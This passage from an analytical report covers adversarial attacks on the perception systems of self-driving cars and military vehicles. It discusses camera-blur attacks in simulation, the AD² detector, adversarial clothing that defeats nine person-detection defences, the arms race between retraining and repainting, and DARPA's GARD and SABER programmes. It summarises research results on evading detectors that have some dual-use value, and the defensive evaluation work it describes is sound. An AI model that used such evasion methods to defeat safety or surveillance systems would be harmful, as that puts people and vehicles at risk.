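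An attacker can also try to deceive camera and lidar with a single object. Paint has little effect on the distances a lidar measures, but the shape of an object affects both its lidar points and its outline and shading in the camera image. The attacker would compute a shape s instead of a flat pattern:

minimise over s: E[ camera score(t(s)) + lidar score(t(s)) ]

where t again stands for changes of distance and angle. If this works, both sensors tend to miss the object from the same positions, so multiplying their separate failure rates would overstate the protection. The attacker has a harder job than with a sticker, since the object has to be solid and the two scores may favour different shapes.

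Extra sensors may not help much even when an attack leaves them alone. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that disturbed only the camera images of two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine several cameras with other sensors, including lidar. One attack simulated in software the blur caused by sound waves shaking a camera's image stabiliser. Each program drove a 1,130-metre route in a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic violation. For example, completing the route with two collisions with other vehicles gives a score of 36.

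| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every eleventh | 36 | 70 |
| Every fourth | 18 | 26.13 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

Blurring fewer than two camera frames a second caused serious errors in Transfuser, even though its lidar worked normally. Interfuser handled occasional blur better, probably because it has a separate safety controller. But the controller also made Interfuser so slow that it ran out of time on the route without blurring.

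The results for the other two attacks were erratic. Severe simulated electromagnetic interference on every frame cut Transfuser's score to 0.26, but the same interference on every fourth frame left it at 100. There was only one route and one score per setting, so the scores depend heavily on whether a disturbance happens to fall at a critical moment.

### Detecting attacked and unfamiliar images

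Sahu and colleagues then built AD², a detector that runs beside the driving program and doesn't need access to its internals. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views, and a small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part compares the three cameras, another compares the current frames with the previous ones, and a final layer labels the input as normal or as one of three attacks: blur, electromagnetic interference or faint perturbations that create ghost objects. In simulation, on a route it had not trained on, AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. A rival detector with about 20 times as many parameters reached 98.1% accuracy.

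AD²'s perfect score on 4,450 samples does not rule out frequent false alarms. The test included 1,780 normal samples, and if they were independent, a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.17% would be consistent with no errors. At 20 frames a second, that would mean up to about 120 false alarms an hour. If each alarm made the car stop, AD² could be unusable, and an attacker could trigger alarms to strand the vehicle.

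Sahu and colleagues also trained AD² on the same three attacks they used to test it. They tried another method, trained only on normal pictures, that flags any picture that looks too different. Such a method could catch new kinds of attack, including the odd paint and poses that other detectors miss. It separated the blurred images perfectly but did no better than chance on the ghost objects. The faint perturbations evidently changed the driving program's behaviour without making the picture look unusual to the detector. Sahu and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about AD². They argue that precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals are hard to produce outside the laboratory, which is plausible for those attacks but not for a printed pattern.

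### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested defences against an attacker who knows about them. They first put patches on people in photographs and tested a defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong activity inside the network. At the usual patch size, the defended detector kept an average precision above 53%, while the undefended one fell to 37.30%. The researchers then made the patches one and a half times as wide. Patches computed without regard to FNC still did little harm, but patches computed against it removed its advantage entirely.

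A person holding a board that size would attract attention, so the team moved the pattern to a shirt and trousers. They computed it on a digital model of a dressed person, viewed from many sides against varied backgrounds, then had the printed cloth tailored. They designed one set to fool the undefended detector, Faster R-CNN, and another, the combined set, to fool three versions at once: undefended, with FNC, and with adversarial training. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera, mostly 4 metres away. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector failed to find the wearer with at least 50% confidence.

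| Defence | How it works | Clothes computed without the defences | Combined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint perturbations of up to 4/255 | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| FNC | Limits strong activity inside the network | 95.31% | 98.44% |
| LGS | Suppresses areas with sharp changes between pixels | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | Looks for areas with too much detail | 25.00% | 69.53% |
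| SAC | Uses a second network to find and remove patches | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| APE | Finds and limits unusual features inside the network | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| UDF | Adds a specially trained frame to the picture | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | Finds areas with too much detail and paints over them | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | Uses a second network to find patches | 96.09% | 96.09% |

SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same rates as no defence, presumably because their networks look for patches and didn't recognise a whole outfit as one. Seven of the nine defences weren't used to compute the combined set, but it still defeated them.

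Adversarial training shows most clearly that a defence's measured strength depends on what the attacker knows about it. It cut the first set of clothes' attack success rate from 96.09% to 5.47%, but a third set, computed against the same adversarially trained detector, fooled it in 76.56% of frames. The third set was less effective against the undefended detector, fooling it in 67.97% of frames, so specialising against the defence weakened the attack elsewhere. The combined set largely avoided this loss.

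The defences did best when the wearer stood sideways, which left less of the pattern in view. Seen from the front, the combined set succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. When the wearer faced towards or away from the camera, the attack's success against LGS and UDF dropped sharply beyond 6 metres. Averaged over all angles, the success rate fell with distance against most defences, but not against adversarial training or Jedi, and it stayed above 20% for every defence at every distance tested.

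The percentages are consistent with counts out of 128 frames, many of them nearly identical because they come from neighbouring moments in the same video, so differences of a few points mean little. The attackers also had full access to the detector, Faster R-CNN, which is an old design. The study shows that these nine defences fail against someone who knows the detector, but it gives much less evidence about whether the clothes would fool a commercial camera.

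Developers therefore need adaptive tests, in which someone who knows the defence tries to defeat it. RobustBench's list shows how much robustness can be overstated without them. The k-winners-take-all defence, published in 2020, has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under the standard AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger search. Another model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adding perturbations computed on the model it was built from reduced this to 64.20%. Four entries that their developers presented as robust score below 2%. RobustBench calls adaptive tests valuable but "very time-consuming" and impossible to standardise, since each defence needs its own attack. It relies on AutoAttack and restricts the kinds of model it accepts.

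If attackers can neither obtain the product nor learn how it works, the non-adaptive result of 5.47% may be closer to what they would achieve than 76.56%. But that protection depends on secrecy, and it ends when someone extracts the model from a camera.

### Retraining against repainting

Defenders who can't block every pattern in advance can keep adding new ones to the training data. This worked against RAND's simulated radar reflectors, but a real opponent would then change the pattern. Who has the advantage depends on how quickly each side responds.

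Let r be the number of days from the first use of a new pattern until the defender has noticed it, collected examples, retrained the model and installed it. Let a be the number of days the attacker then needs to notice the change and switch to another pattern. If each update defeats the current pattern but not the next one, the attacker has a working pattern for a share of the time equal to

r / (r + a)

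The attacker is ahead 75% of the time when r = 30 and a = 10, but less than 5% of the time when r = 3 and a = 60.

Collecting examples may take longer than training. If a model needs 2,000 pictures of a new paint scheme and drones bring back 50 usable ones a day, collection takes 40 days. Developers can shorten this by rendering the pattern on digital vehicles, though the renderings may differ from real paint. Developers also have to notice the pattern before they can start collecting examples. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, based on five scenarios, warns that states may struggle to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction. That uncertainty would lengthen r, especially for hiding attacks.

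The attacker's delay depends mostly on how many objects it has to change and how easily it can test the changes. A person can print a new shirt in a day, but an army that repaints 20 trucks a day needs 50 days for 1,000, while one software update can reach every drone that uses the model. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can test a new pattern on the latest version immediately, but an army that can't test its enemy's drones has to infer from its losses whether the old paint still works, which could require data on hundreds of trucks.

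Defenders should do well against a large, uniform fleet if its owner can't see the model and they notice the pattern. Attackers have better prospects when they use only a few objects, have a copy of the product and produce an effect that nobody notices. Defenders can also gain a lasting advantage if training on many paint schemes teaches the model to rely on shape instead of colour, because each update then weakens future patterns too. Attackers would then need another method, such as covering the object's outline. RAND concludes from a scenario study that attacks on AI "may tip the offence-defence balance in favour of the offence", but scenarios can't establish how quickly either side adapts.

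### DARPA's programmes

DARPA has spent years trying to find defences that don't depend on knowing the attack. In *GARD*, its account of the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme, the agency notes that existing defences work only against particular attacks and sets the goal of protecting against broad categories of attack. It also criticises tests that use simple measures with little relevance to security.

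GARD's public results are mostly tools for testing. Its researchers released Armory, a platform that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. According to DARPA (2021), users can alter these scenarios to see whether a defence still works. The researchers also released a library of attacks and defences, a set of images of physical patches, and a collection of "test dummies", which are simple defences for practising evaluation. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA passed defensive capabilities from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in March 2024. The agency's account gives no success rate for any defence in the field, so the transfer does not show that the broad protection GARD sought now exists.

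The next programme shifted the emphasis from building defences to measuring the danger. DARPA's *SABER* describes a plan for a standing "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack military ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. It says that nobody has demonstrated the theoretical attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says this is because most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. This supports the sceptics' complaint about the evidence, but not their conclusion that the danger is small.

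Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an attacker could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The red team is due to spend nine months on exercises against ground vehicles and then repeat them with drones. When a prospective contractor asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team would have to consider several: colour cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. The red team will also receive different amounts of information about its targets, so the exercises could measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters on a real vehicle.

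*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI)* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026. If the programme's 24 months began around then, the drone exercises would run into late 2027.
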